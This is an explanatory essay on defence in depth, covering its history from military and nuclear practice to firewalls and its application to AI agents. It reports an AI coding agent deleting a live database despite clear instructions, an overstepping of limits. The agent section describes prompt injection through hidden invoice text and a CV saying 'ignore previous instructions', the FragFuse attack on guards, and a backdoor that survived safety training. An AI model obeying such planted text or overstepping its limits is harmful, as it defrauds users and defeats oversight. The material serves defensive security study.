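# Defence in depth: layered security, its history, and consistent enforcement from operating systems to AI agents

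## Layers, access checks and AI agents: the basic ideas

Defence in depth means protecting something with several different safeguards, so that no single failure exposes it. In computing, it is the usual reason an organisation uses a firewall, passwords and backups together.

Suppose a company keeps a file of its suppliers' bank details. It pays whatever account number is in the file, so anyone who can change a number can redirect a supplier's payments, and anyone who can copy the file can use it to attempt fraud. The company protects the file with a network firewall, a login, a payments application with its own rules, database permissions, encryption and a log. Under the company's rules, clerks in the accounts department may read the bank details of the suppliers they handle. A clerk may also enter a new account number, but the change takes effect only after a second employee approves it.

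### One request and six safeguards

A clerk wants to check a supplier's account number before paying an invoice. The clerk's computer opens a connection to the company's server, and a firewall checks the network addresses at both ends and the type of service requested against a list of rules. It blocks a stranger's machine on the internet but allows every connection from the accounts office, regardless of who is using the computer or what they are about to do.

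Next the clerk types a password and a one-time code. If both are correct, they tie the connection to a named employee, which the firewall could not do. This step is called authentication. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from authorization, the decision to permit or deny access to a particular resource. The clerk and the company's receptionist can both log in, but only the clerk needs access to the bank details. A thief with the clerk's password and code can log in too.

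The payments application can check more because it holds the clerk's name, the supplier's record and the list of who handles which supplier. It can stop a clerk from opening a colleague's supplier record, and it can hold a new account number until a second employee approves it. Of the six safeguards, only this one contains the company's rules in roughly the form the managers wrote them.

The application then queries the database. In this company, as in many, it uses one account of its own for all employees. The database permissions let that account read and update the supplier table but give it no access to the payroll table, so a flaw in the payments application will not expose anybody's salary. But the permissions cannot stop one clerk from reaching another clerk's suppliers, because every query from the application arrives under the same account.

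Encryption protects against a different danger, theft of the disk. The database stores its files in encrypted form, so a thief can't read them without the key. But the database decrypts the record for the clerk's query, and it would do the same for an impostor's query that reached it.

Only the log remains, and it doesn't block any queries. For each query, it lists the time, the record and the account used, plus the clerk's name if the application supplies it. An auditor who reads the log in the morning can see that somebody opened four hundred supplier records at 3 a.m.

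### Subjects, policies and routes

The clerk in this story is the *subject*, meaning whoever or whatever makes a request. Reading is the *action* and the supplier's record is the *resource*. Hu and colleagues call the last two the "operation" and the "object". Under their definition, a subject can also be a program or device that acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to do what it does.

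A *policy* is a set of rules for who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions, such as the time of day, where a request comes from or the current level of threat. Policies usually begin as ordinary sentences, which can be ambiguous. Hu and colleagues describe how somebody then has to translate them into rules that a machine can execute, and may have to split one sentence into different rules for different systems. The company's few sentences about clerks and suppliers have become a list of addresses in the firewall, a grant of rights to one account in the database, and a table of clerks and suppliers in the payments application, whose rules are the only ones that include the second employee.

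Each of the six safeguards is a *layer*, meaning a safeguard or group of safeguards that can stop or reveal an attack when the others fail. The log is a layer because it can reveal an attack, even though it doesn't stop one.

The clerk's request met all six layers because it took the ordinary way in. A *route* is a path by which a request can reach a resource, including any checks along it, and the supplier file has at least three. A database administrator connects straight to the database to repair it, which bypasses the payments application and its rule about a second employee. Every night a program also copies the file to a storage firm as a backup. Someone who breaks into the storage firm bypasses the company's firewall, login and database permissions, so whether the bank details stay secret depends on whether the company encrypted the copy. The six layers therefore protect the file on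 only one route, and an attacker can look for another.

### Preventing, detecting and recovering

Layers also differ in when they act. Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2024), a guide for organisations of any size, sorts the aims of security into six functions. Govern and Identify concern an organisation's strategy and its understanding of what it owns and what threatens it. The other four follow the course of an attack. Protect covers safeguards that prevent an attack or make it less likely or less harmful, Detect covers finding and analysing one, Respond covers containing it, and Recover covers restoring what it damaged.

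Five of the company's layers are for prevention. The log is for detection, which works only if somebody reads it or a program raises an alarm based on it. For recovery, the company needs things that were not involved in the clerk's request, such as the previous night's backup and a bank that will try to recall a payment.

How far detection and recovery can make up for failed prevention depends on the harm. Suppose a fraudster changes an account number in a company's supplier file on Monday, and the company pays its suppliers on Friday. If the company finds the change in its log on Wednesday, it can restore the old number and lose nothing. If the fraudster copied the file on Monday, the company can still warn its suppliers on Wednesday, but restoring a backup won't remove the fraudster's copy. Prevention therefore matters much more for keeping data secret than for keeping it accurate, and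 the supplier file needs both. The company must also set up detection, response and recovery before it needs them. In NIST's scheme, protection and detection run continuously, and the means to respond and recover are ready at all times.

### Deciding and enforcing

When the clerk tries to open the supplier's record, the *decision point* works out whether the policy allows it. It applies the policy to the subject, the action, the resource and the conditions, and returns allow or deny. The *enforcement point* sits between the clerk and the record. It holds the request until the answer arrives, then lets the request through or blocks it.

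One component often does both, as the payments application does here. NIST notes in its catalogue of security controls that this arrangement is not required and not always the best one. A larger company might have a payments application, a reporting tool and a mobile app that all use the supplier file, and have each of them send its access requests to one central decision service. Hu and colleagues describe that design and an alternative, in which separate departments run their own decision points but draw their policies from a common store. When the work is split, the decision has to travel between systems, and the company has to protect it on the way, since an attacker who can turn a "deny" into an "allow" doesn't need to change the policy.

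The distinction is useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the clerk moved to the marketing department in March and nobody updated the staff list. In April the clerk opens a supplier's record, the decision point consults the list and returns "allow", and the application shows the record. Enforcement worked, but the decision was wrong because the list was out of date. Hu and colleagues warn of a common form of this fault, in which users accumulate privileges over the years because nobody removes the old ones.

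Even if the staff list is perfect, a developer might add a button that exports supplier records to a spreadsheet and forget to make it consult the decision point. The export would then succeed, even though the policy forbids it and the decision point would have returned "deny". Improving the policy won't fix this. The company needs assurance that every request is checked, which is part of the idea of a reference monitor, an enforcement mechanism that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with and that is small enough to verify.

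### Giving the clerk an agent

The company now gives the clerk an AI agent to help with invoices. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, calls such a system hybrid software because it joins a model to ordinary programs. Programmers largely fix the steps of a conventional payments application in advance, whereas an agent can choose its next step based on the task and what it has just read.

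A *tool call* is an agent's request to run a program, read or change data, or use an outside service. Kim and colleagues separate tools that retrieve information from tools that change something in the world. The clerk's agent has both kinds. It can read the inbox and look up a supplier in the payments database, and it can update the supplier's record there.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools offered by separate servers. A call is a short structured message containing the tool's name and its arguments, here perhaps the name of an update tool, a supplier's number and a new account number. The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification requires servers to have proper access controls and recommends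 that a person always be able to deny a call. The people who build and run each server have to decide what those controls should allow in a given company.

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one continuous text, and current models enforce no security boundary between the two.

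The same trick works on invoices. The clerk's inbox receives an email with a plausible bill and, in white text on a white background, a sentence saying to replace the supplier's account number with another. The agent reads the email, the model treats the sentence as part of its task, and the agent calls the update tool. The firewall allows the call because it comes from inside the office. The login check doesn't stop it because the agent is working in the session the clerk opened that morning. The rule about a second employee would catch the change, but it exists only in the payments application, and the developers, in a hurry, connected the update tool directly to the database using the application's own account. That account has permission to update the table. Encryption doesn't prevent the change either. The log records it without a clerk's name, and an auditor may not notice the entry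 before Friday.

A fraudster may not need the hidden sentence. Kim and colleagues list a separate kind of attack in which the planted material contains only false data and no instruction. One of their examples is a value that an attacker supplies for a sensitive financial field. An invoice with the wrong account number, which the agent copies into the file, would be such an attack.

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can steer any tool the model can call. He also passes on a simple rule for limiting the damage: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the company isn't allowed to change its bank records, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to either. The company could enforce this outside the model and add other layers around the agent, such as filters on incoming text and a person who approves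 each change.

Governments have given similar advice. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and counterpart agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies' central message was that organisations should apply security principles they already have, including defence in depth, and that agents do not require an entirely new security discipline.

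After that advice, the company with the supplier file still has two questions. The first is how much more protection it would get by buying a seventh layer. The second is what makes several layers apply the same rules, since only one layer applied its sound rule about the second employee.

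## What counts as defence in depth

A salesperson might offer the company a seventh safeguard for the supplier file and call it another layer. Whether it is one depends on what it would do during an attack that the existing six had failed to stop. A safeguard is a further layer against an attack if it meets three conditions:

- It can stop or reveal the attack after the attack has passed the other safeguards.
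- It does not fail merely because they have failed.
- The attacker has to deal with it, because no route to the goal avoids it.

Defence in depth against an attack means having at least two such layers on every route the attack could take. An attacker can deal with a log by deleting it, or by finishing the attack before anybody reads it.

The number of layers depends on the attack. Suppose a thief abroad has stolen the clerk's password and one-time code and wants to change an account number. The thief can get past the login, but the firewall still blocks an unknown machine, the payments application holds the change for a second employee to approve, and the log shows an odd entry. The database permissions and the encryption don't help, because the request arrives through the application like any other. So three of the five remaining safeguards are layers against this thief. If the thief works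 from the clerk's own desk, the firewall no longer helps and two layers are left. If that thief only wants to copy the records of the clerk's own suppliers, the application allows it, and the log can only reveal the theft afterwards.

The closest published definition is in a textbook chapter by Schneider (2007), who requires a collection of "complementary" mechanisms. They must be independent, so that an attack that compromises one is unlikely to compromise the others, and they must overlap, so that an attacker has to compromise several. The test above also requires that a safeguard be able to act on the attack in question. Disk encryption, for example, can't act against an impostor who has logged in. Schneider warns that his two requirements are hard to satisfy because they cover all attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet. Any judgement that something is a layer is therefore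 provisional.

### The official wording

Official definitions are looser. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects several. Oman's definition gives the purpose as guarding against the failure of a single security component. In NIST's, people, technology and operations establish "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses nearly the same words but writes "a variety of barriers", which suggests that the barriers should differ. None of these definitions would help the company decide whether to count a particular safeguard.

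PL-8(1) is more useful to an engineer. It is an optional addition to one of the controls (NIST's word for safeguards) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53 Revision 5). Under PL-8(1), the organisation allocates controls of its choice to particular locations and architectural layers, and ensures that they "operate in a coordinated and mutually reinforcing manner". NIST explains that adversaries should have to overcome multiple controls, so that an attack takes more work and is more likely to be detected. That matches the third condition of the test.

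NIST uses "coordination" more narrowly than the word suggests, to mean that an attack involving one control should not cause trouble by interfering with the others. Its examples are system lockout and cascading alarms. A fraudster could, for instance, type wrong passwords until the login locked out every employee who can reverse a payment. Two controls can be coordinated in this sense and still give different answers to the same request. The payments application and the agent's update tool never interfere with each other, but only one of them requires a second employee.

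PL-8(1) also doesn't require the controls to fail for different reasons. The next addition, PL-8(2), comes closer by requiring different suppliers. NIST reasons that anti-virus makers update their products at different times and have different priorities, so using several products makes it more likely that at least one will detect a given piece of malicious code. But an organisation can adopt PL-8(1) without PL-8(2).

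NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) has a stricter definition. It requires several barriers along the path to a loss, with no reliance on any single one, and successive barriers must differ in kind, including technical, operational and organisational ones. The company's second employee would be an organisational barrier. According to the guide, defence in depth helps to keep one failure from causing an unacceptable loss, but it does not keep that failure from starting a different chain of events that ends in loss.

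### Redundancy, diversity and other neighbours

*Redundancy* means having more than one of the same thing. If the company runs a second database server, payments continue when the first breaks, but an impostor who could fool the first server could also fool the second. NIST's guide warns that a single event can make identical elements fail in the same way. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several layers at once.

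The guide's remedy is *diversity*, meaning differences in design, technology or supplier. Diverse safeguards are less likely to fail together, but they aren't defence in depth if each protects a different way in, because an attacker then needs to get past only one. NIST also notes that the extra hardware, maintenance and training may cost more than the diversity is worth, and that a more varied system is harder to predict.

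*Perimeter defence* concentrates protection at a boundary. Schneider compares it to the walls of a medieval city, which needs openings for trade but loses the walls' protection if the openings are too large or too numerous. Firewalls come under the same pressure when business partners want direct access to each other's systems. A perimeter can be one good layer, but on its own it does nothing about an attack that begins inside, as the hidden sentence in the invoice did once the agent had read it.

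*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the rights it needs for its task. In Schneider's example, a spell checker needs to read the document and the dictionary but no other files. The aim is to limit what an attacker gains by taking over the spell checker. The same restriction can also be a layer against some attacks. For example, the company's database permissions are a layer against attacks on the payroll table but not on the supplier table.

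*Zero trust* is a later answer to the weakness of perimeters. According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for engineers, a zero-trust system authorises each operation on its own merits, and not because a previous layer let the request through. A company could follow that rule with a single strict check on every request, and so have zero trust without depth. The company with the supplier file has depth without zero trust, because it has six safeguards but its database accepts whatever the payments application sends.

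### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of defence in depth comes from research on accidents. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), described the defences of hospitals, aircraft and power plants as slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others are procedures or people, such as surgeons and pilots. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom does harm by itself, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason developed this image over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020).

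People who use the Swiss cheese model interpret it differently. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 volunteers who considered themselves familiar with the model, most of whom worked in health-care quality. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice, though the model supports both. Only 16% accepted that a slice could be a procedure that lessens the consequences of an error, as the company's backup does. The volunteers may not be typical of the profession.

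For security, the Swiss cheese model's larger gap is that it leaves out the attacker. In Perneger's summary, the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they happen to align. But a fraudster doesn't have to rely on chance. He can telephone the accounts department to learn when the usual approver is on holiday, send the false invoice that week, and try a different wording if it fails. He can also make a hole by stealing a password or bribing an employee. Schneider writes that the attacker needs to find only one exploitable weakness, while the defender has to worry about all of them.

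In Reason's drawing, the arrow goes through every slice, but an attacker who steals the backup from the storage firm bypasses most of the layers. This is why the test requires that no route avoids the safeguard. A clean record is also weaker evidence in security than in accident prevention. If a gap opens for ten minutes a year, a random hazard will rarely meet it, but an attacker who knows about it can exploit it every time.

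### Five hard cases

**Two identical firewalls.** The company places a second firewall behind the first, with the same make and rules. The second allows every connection that the first allows, and an attacker can use the same software flaw to get through both, so the two firewalls count as one layer against those attacks. The second firewall helps if an administrator mistakenly deletes a rule from only the first. Buying the second from another supplier, as in PL-8(2), would address the shared software flaw, but not a bad rule that the administrator copies to both.

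Suppose a company uses three text filters, all running on the same language model, to check incoming email before its agent reads it. One looks for hidden instructions, another for signs of fraud, and the third for forged invoices. They could count as more than one layer, because their instructions differ and one may catch what another misses. But wording that causes the model to misread an email in one filter may well do so in all three. The company has to test this by running the same attacks against each filter and checking whether they miss the same ones, since a diagram of the system won't show it. Until then, it would be prudent to count the filters as one layer.

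**A log nobody reads.** NIST's control for remote maintenance, which would apply when the company's database administrator works from home, requires the organisation to log the sessions and, as a separate duty, to review the records for anomalous behaviour. An unread log is still useful to investigators afterwards, but a log counts as a layer against the fraudulent payment only if somebody reads it before Friday. If it sits on a server that the attacker controls, the attacker can erase it, so it fails because the other safeguards failed.

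The company encrypts its nightly backup and, for convenience, stores the key in the same folder at the storage firm. Anyone who breaks in and copies the folder gets both. NIST's engineering guide describes encryption as a way to limit access to whoever owns the key, which here includes the thief. If the company keeps the key on a separate system with a separate login, the same encryption becomes a second layer.

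If a clerk's phone has the password saved in its browser and receives the one-time code by text message, a thief with the unlocked phone has both. The password and code are then one layer against that thief, but two against a stranger who tricks the clerk into revealing only the password. Schneider finds the same problem in cash machines. A bank card and PIN are two layers against a pickpocket, who gets the card but not the PIN, while a kidnapper can get both from the card holder.

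The cash machine also shows that perfect independence is impossible, because safeguards in one system always have something in common, if only the people who use them. Schneider sees no scientific basis for deciding in advance which similarities an attacker could exploit, and leaves that to experience and judgement. He still expects a careful approximation of independence to be stronger than one mechanism alone.

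### Is a safety-trained model one layer or several?

Developers of AI agents often rely on several measures that all act on the language model itself. They train it to refuse harmful requests, retrain it on successful attacks, and write rules into its prompt. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, an IBM Research paper published in September, Baracaldo (2026) argues that these measures together are still one layer. The paper compares a model to a doughnut whose hole stands for random errors, successful attacks and instructions it fails to follow. Safety training makes the hole smaller, but no method yet closes it.

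Baracaldo is harsher about rules in prompts, calling them "Pretty Please" enforcement. Such a rule may guide the model, but nothing outside the model makes it comply. With hard enforcement, by contrast, ordinary software applies a precise rule and gives the same answer each time. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Such failures can happen without an attacker. Baracaldo cites Jha and colleagues, who gave agents simple errors to deal with, such as a missing file, and found that 64.7% of the runs with such errors led to dangerous actions.

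The paper uses the word "layer" for more than hard enforcement. It accepts that NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that stands between the user and the model, adds defence in depth, although the toolkit's decisions also rest partly on a language model. Baracaldo cares that the protection is outside the model it protects, because "the same model cannot guard itself". But even separate guards may share that model's weaknesses. FragFuse, an attack that hides a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's memory, defeated both the access rules in four agents' prompts and three purpose-built guards that use language models.

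There is a reasonable case for counting a trained model as more than one layer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat different techniques for making models safe as possible layers, and ask under what conditions each would fail. Feedback from human raters fails if the raters can't recognise bad behaviour. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, fails if the behaviour in question has no stable pattern. Because these weaknesses differ, one technique might work where the other fails. From this point of view, counting layers by the number of models is as arbitrary as counting the payments application and the database permissions as one layer because they ran on the same computer.

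Vauban's *Defense Complementarity*, the documentation of a software package, reports a combined rate of 88.2% for two language model defences, CAST and SIC. Each tended to catch attacks that evaded the other. This is a software maker's result for one pair of defences, and an attacker who knew about both might look for an attack that beats them together.

In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them, with notable variation. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) that favours Baracaldo's side. In it, feedback from human raters, further training on good answers and training on attacks together failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

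By the three-part test, Baracaldo has the stronger argument about training and prompts, but not about everything that happens inside a model. Human feedback and retraining both adjust the same set of numbers, which produces one response. If the model follows an attacker's hidden sentence, the attack has got past all of the model's training and the rules in its prompt at once. In Reason's picture, each round of training plugs holes in an existing slice. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity can still halt a tool call after the model has chosen the wrong action. It counts as a further layer if tests show that it catches attacks that succeed against the model. The rule about a second employee would count without such tests, provided that the agent's update tool could not bypass it.

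## How defence in depth came into computing

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military, where it means giving up ground on purpose to gain time, something most computer systems can't do. The defending army holds its front line lightly, lets the attacker advance until he is tired and far from his supplies, and then counterattacks.

The German army fought this way on the Western Front from the winter of 1916–17. Until then it had packed soldiers into the foremost trenches, where Allied shells killed them in large numbers. Under the new method, which historians call elastic defence, a few outposts covered the front of a deep zone, scattered strongpoints stood behind them, and fresh divisions waited in the rear to retake lost ground. In *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976), the strategist Edward Luttwak applied the phrase "defence in depth" to Rome after the crises of the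 third century. In his account, earlier emperors tried to stop invaders at the frontier, while later ones let them in and fought them among fortified towns inside the provinces, which suffered badly. Other historians doubt that the emperors had any such plan.

Computing kept the military idea of several obstacles but dropped the retreat. The company with the supplier file has no ground to give up, and if a thief copies the bank details, no counterattack will bring them back. Distance doesn't protect the company either. *Defense in Depth* (Small, 2011), a paper published by the SANS Institute, an American security training company, points out that an army weakens as it moves away from home, while an online attacker can do as much harm from the other side of the planet as from the car park.

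### Independent layers in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers use the phrase in a sense closer to computing's. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes five levels of defence that an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency laid out. The first is meant to prevent any departure from normal operation. Later levels protect the reactor core, and the last limits the consequences of an accident. Agencies disagree about the number of levels, and some count only two, prevention and mitigation.

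The industry also explicitly required layers to be independent, so that one event would not defeat several at once. Fukushima Daiichi had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, but the 2011 tsunami disabled several of these power sources together. Ee and colleagues cite the view that the owner should have waterproofed some of them or moved them to higher ground.

Their other example is a nuclear bomb that fell from a B-52 over North Carolina in 1961. It had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. The accident supports having a fourth mechanism, but it also shows that the number of mechanisms is a poor measure of safety when one accident can disable three of them.

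Ee and colleagues warn against copying the nuclear approach directly into software. Operators can usually make a reactor safe by shutting it down, its accidents follow a fairly standard course, and engineers can estimate how often its hardware will fail. Software has many more designs and ways of failing, and attackers look for its weak points.

### The Ware report and the principles of 1975

In the late 1960s, a defence contractor in St Louis was using an IBM mainframe for classified work on a fighter aircraft. It asked the US Department of Defense for permission to sell time on the machine to local businesses, which would connect from remote terminals while the classified work continued. The department had no policy for this, so it set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The task force delivered a classified report in 1970, and RAND published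 it openly nine years later as *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1979).

The task force concluded that a secure system needs a combination of hardware, software, communication, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards. It expected a team of specialists to work out the right combination for each installation. This is an early argument against relying on one kind of protection, but combining safeguards doesn't necessarily provide defence in depth. A lock on the computer room keeps intruders out and encryption on a telephone line protects against eavesdroppers, but neither will stop an attacker who has already got past the other.

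Writers often credit defence in depth to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, whose 1975 tutorial is among the best-known papers in computer security. For example, *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a proposal for separating an AI agent's reasoning from its actions, credits them with the rule that security should not depend on a single mechanism.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles, and defence in depth is not among them. Designers should keep the mechanism simple, refuse access by default, check every access, avoid relying on a secret design, require two keys where feasible, grant few privileges, share little machinery between users and make the protection easy to use. They add two principles from physical security, work factor and compromise recording, which they think apply only imperfectly to computers.

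Of the 1975 principles, separation of privilege comes nearest to defence in depth. It recommends a lock with two keys that different people can hold, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The company's rule about a second employee is an example. But the principle does not cover a second barrier for an attacker who gets past the lock some other way. Least common mechanism, which discourages parts that all users share, also resembles the demand for independent layers. Smith (2012) compares the 1975 list with later ones in *Security Design Principles* and writes that defence in depth "echoes" this principle but addresses a separate problem.

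Fokou therefore credits Saltzer and Schroeder with too much, though the attribution has some basis. They described one important case of defence in depth but did not list the principle itself. Their call for a small and simple design even conflicts with it, since every extra layer adds more to inspect. Much of the research of the 1970s aimed to make a single mechanism trustworthy, including James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, which introduced the reference monitor.

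Smith finds layering stated outright in a list of 33 engineering principles that a NIST team began in 2001. Principle 16 is to implement layered security and ensure there is no single point of vulnerability. By then, firewall builders had been giving the same advice for years.

### Firewalls and choke points

In the 1990s, many organisations connected their networks to the internet and relied on a firewall to keep strangers out. Avolio (1994), in *Security on the Internet*, warned that firewalls were not enough. He wrote that organisations were choosing their defences with little more information than a house buyer who knows only that the house is red and has to decide whether a dead bolt on the front door would secure it.

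A year later, Brent Chapman and Elizabeth Zwicky published *Building Internet Firewalls*, a handbook that lists defence in depth among its basic strategies. They advise readers to install several mechanisms that back each other up, and give the example of a front door with both a doorknob lock and a dead bolt. They recommend that an organisation protect its network with a firewall, secure individual computers, and train the people who use them.

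In one of their examples, a firewall may contain two packet filters, which accept or reject small units of network traffic. The filters have different jobs, but administrators commonly set the second to also reject traffic that the first should already have rejected. These extra rules back up the first filter. They do nothing while it works, but may stop an attack if somebody has misconfigured it. In another example, an administrator who doesn't want a machine to receive mail should block mail at the firewall and also remove the mail programs from the machine. The second measure would still work if the firewall failed completely, because it doesn't depend on filtering.

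In *Building Internet Firewalls*, Chapman and Zwicky treat the *choke point* as a strategy separate from defence in depth. A choke point is a narrow channel that every attacker has to use and the defender can watch, like a toll booth on a bridge. A firewall is a choke point only if it sits on the organisation's sole connection to the internet. Chapman and Zwicky ask why anyone would attack the firewall if the organisation also has dozens of unsecured dial-up lines. A connection to a business partner that has its own internet link is even worse, because an attacker can reach it without a modem.

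They also answer the objection that a choke point makes security depend on a single place. They agree that it does, but reply that the defender can guard that place carefully. A defender who divides his attention among many entrances will probably guard none of them well, and an attacker can stage a diversion at one while breaking in through another.

Depth helps when a safeguard fails, and a choke point forces attackers to go through the safeguard. For the company, a seventh safeguard in the payments application would add depth on the clerk's route to the supplier file but would not protect the administrator's direct connection or the nightly backup. The table of contents of O'Reilly's second edition still lists the two strategies separately, along with a third called "diversity of defense". Subheadings under the third include common configuration and common heritage, two ways that different-looking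 products can share a weakness.

### The Pentagon's castle

In February 2000, the Joint Staff of the US armed forces issued a brochure that made defence in depth the military's approach to protecting its computers. The brochure used the medieval castle as its model. Wooden keeps of the eleventh century could burn. The stone keeps that followed were safer, but their defenders could not easily fight back. Later builders added towers, ditches, a second curtain wall, and gates from which defenders could make raids.

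The brochure describes a defence that combines people, operations and technology. People need training and vetting. Operations include written policies, monitoring, incident response and plans for keeping essential systems running. Technology includes firewalls, encryption and backups. The brochure warns that using the same method on successive barriers may not work against a variety of attacks, and that the strengths of one safeguard should make up for the weaknesses of another. It also says that every route to a sensitive system should be defended.

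The Joint Staff's brochure divides the military's systems into *enclaves*, each under one authority with a "common, uniform policy" on security. So the Joint Staff wanted consistent rules within an enclave, and the brochure relies on directives, standards, training and audits to achieve them. It also says that security measures should work together and not conflict. As with NIST's "coordination", two measures can meet that requirement and still treat the same request differently.

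The National Security Agency (NSA) gave a more precise account in *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper that cites a glossary from September 2000. It keeps the three elements and argues that even the best products have weaknesses that an adversary will eventually find. An organisation should therefore put several mechanisms between the adversary and the target. Each must present a "unique" obstacle, and each should both protect and detect, so that an attacker runs a greater risk of discovery. The NSA gives examples for five classes of attack:

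| Class of attack | First line of defence | Second line of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, such as listening to communications | Encryption of network links and measures that conceal traffic patterns | Applications with their own security |
| Active, over the network | Defences at the enclave's boundary | Defences on the computers inside |
| Insider | Physical and personnel security | Authenticated access controls and audit |
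| Close-in, by someone physically near the equipment | Physical and personnel security | Countermeasures against technical surveillance |
| Distribution, by tampering with a product before it arrives | Trusted development and delivery of software | Integrity checks while the software runs |

The table lists layers of defence separately for each attack. Vetting employees does nothing against an eavesdropper, so it is listed only for attacks it can help stop. The NSA's other example, a firewall at the outer boundary with another inside it, is a weaker fit for the requirement that each layer present a unique obstacle. The arrangement works best if the inner firewall applies finer rules, as the paper suggests it may.

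The NSA can't have introduced defence in depth to computing with this paper, though some accounts say the agency conceived the idea for computers. Chapman and Zwicky's book came out five years before the glossary that the NSA cites. The military documents had a lasting influence on the wording, however. A Defense Department directive of October 2002 defined defence in depth by the integration of people, technology and operations, and NIST's current definition names the same three.

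Companies applied the scheme too. McIntyre (2001), in *Defense in Depth*, describes a large enterprise that was building "secure enclaves" around its mail servers and other critical systems, inside its existing firewalls. Each enclave needed its own firewall, intrusion sensors, and machines set up to an agreed security standard. The aim was to avoid what Hartman (2001), in *Securing E-commerce*, calls a crunchy outside with a chewy middle. McIntyre adds that the enterprise still had to find and close back doors into its network, and that it needed tools that could process logs on its scale.

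### An impractical strategy?

Ten years later, Small called defence in depth an impractical strategy for computer networks. He first objects that security professionals practise only part of it. Layers are supposed to exhaust the attacker so that the defender can counterattack and destroy him. A private company can't counterattack, since doing so would be illegal, ethically doubtful and likely to provoke more attacks. An intruder it ejects can therefore return and try something else.

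Small thinks the strategy now wears down defenders instead of attackers. Defenders run out of money and staff buying and maintaining many products that need different skills. Attackers can obtain the same products and test their malware against them before using it. Layers also divide the work among separate teams, each of which may see one odd event and miss the pattern. Small quotes the organisers of a US government workshop, who argued that determined adversaries can structure an attack to pass through every layer.

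He cites break-ins from around 2011 as evidence. One at the security company RSA reportedly cost $66 million, and another exposed the financial data of more than 360,000 Citigroup customers. He argues that if defence in depth worked, successful attacks should have become rarer as it matured.

Small expects defenders of the model to reply that the victims deployed their layers badly, bought the wrong tools, trained people poorly or didn't read the right logs. He accepts that these explanations are often partly true, but still holds the model partly responsible because complying with it gives organisations a false sense of security. He has a point, because if every break-in is blamed on bad deployment, none can count as evidence against the strategy.

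Even so, a list of break-ins can't show that layers don't help, because it leaves out the attacks that layers stopped and includes no comparison with similar organisations that had fewer layers. There were also more attackers and targets over time, so successful attacks could have increased even if each layer helped. Small's point about cost is stronger because it holds even if every layer works. The company has to pay someone to maintain a seventh safeguard and read its alerts, and that person may have less time for the other six.

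The missing counterattack is mainly a reason to object to the name. The Joint Staff included counterattacks in its plans, comparing them to raids from a castle, but companies that adopted the phrase had no army to counterattack with. In *Defense In Depth* (2012), a blog post on the security of industrial control systems, Dale Peterson is also sceptical of military comparisons and would rather see real cases in which attackers got round a firewall. He accepts one comparison, between a firewalled perimeter and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. But that comparison is an argument against relying on a single line that attackers can get round, which Chapman and Zwicky had warned about, not against having several lines.

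Small's own proposal, "Sustained Cyber-Siege Defense", still uses layers. He tells organisations to expect intruders to get in, make it harder to take data out, share information about attacks, and use overlapping products so that one catches what another misses. He takes the term "defence in breadth" from Kewley and Lowry, who define it as several mechanisms across several classes of attack. In their 2004 paper on an experiment with attackers, they concluded that depth without breadth can be ineffective against a sophisticated adversary. This is a good reason for a company that piles safeguards onto one route to keep its layers but arrange them better.

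The phrase is still used despite the criticism. SANS Institute's *Defense in Depth* (2025), an infographic produced with the software company Broadcom, recommends layers that can prevent, detect and respond when another layer fails. Broadcom sells security products, so its endorsement shows only that the term is still used to sell them.

### From the perimeter to the resource

A different group of critics objected to relying on the perimeter. In 2004, security managers from large companies founded the Jericho Forum, named after the city whose walls fell down. The companies' employees worked from home, and their suppliers and customers needed access to internal systems, so each firewall had a growing number of openings. The forum called this weakening of the boundary "de-perimeterisation". It accepted that boundary firewalls could still provide basic protection, but argued that individual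 systems and data would need their own defences.

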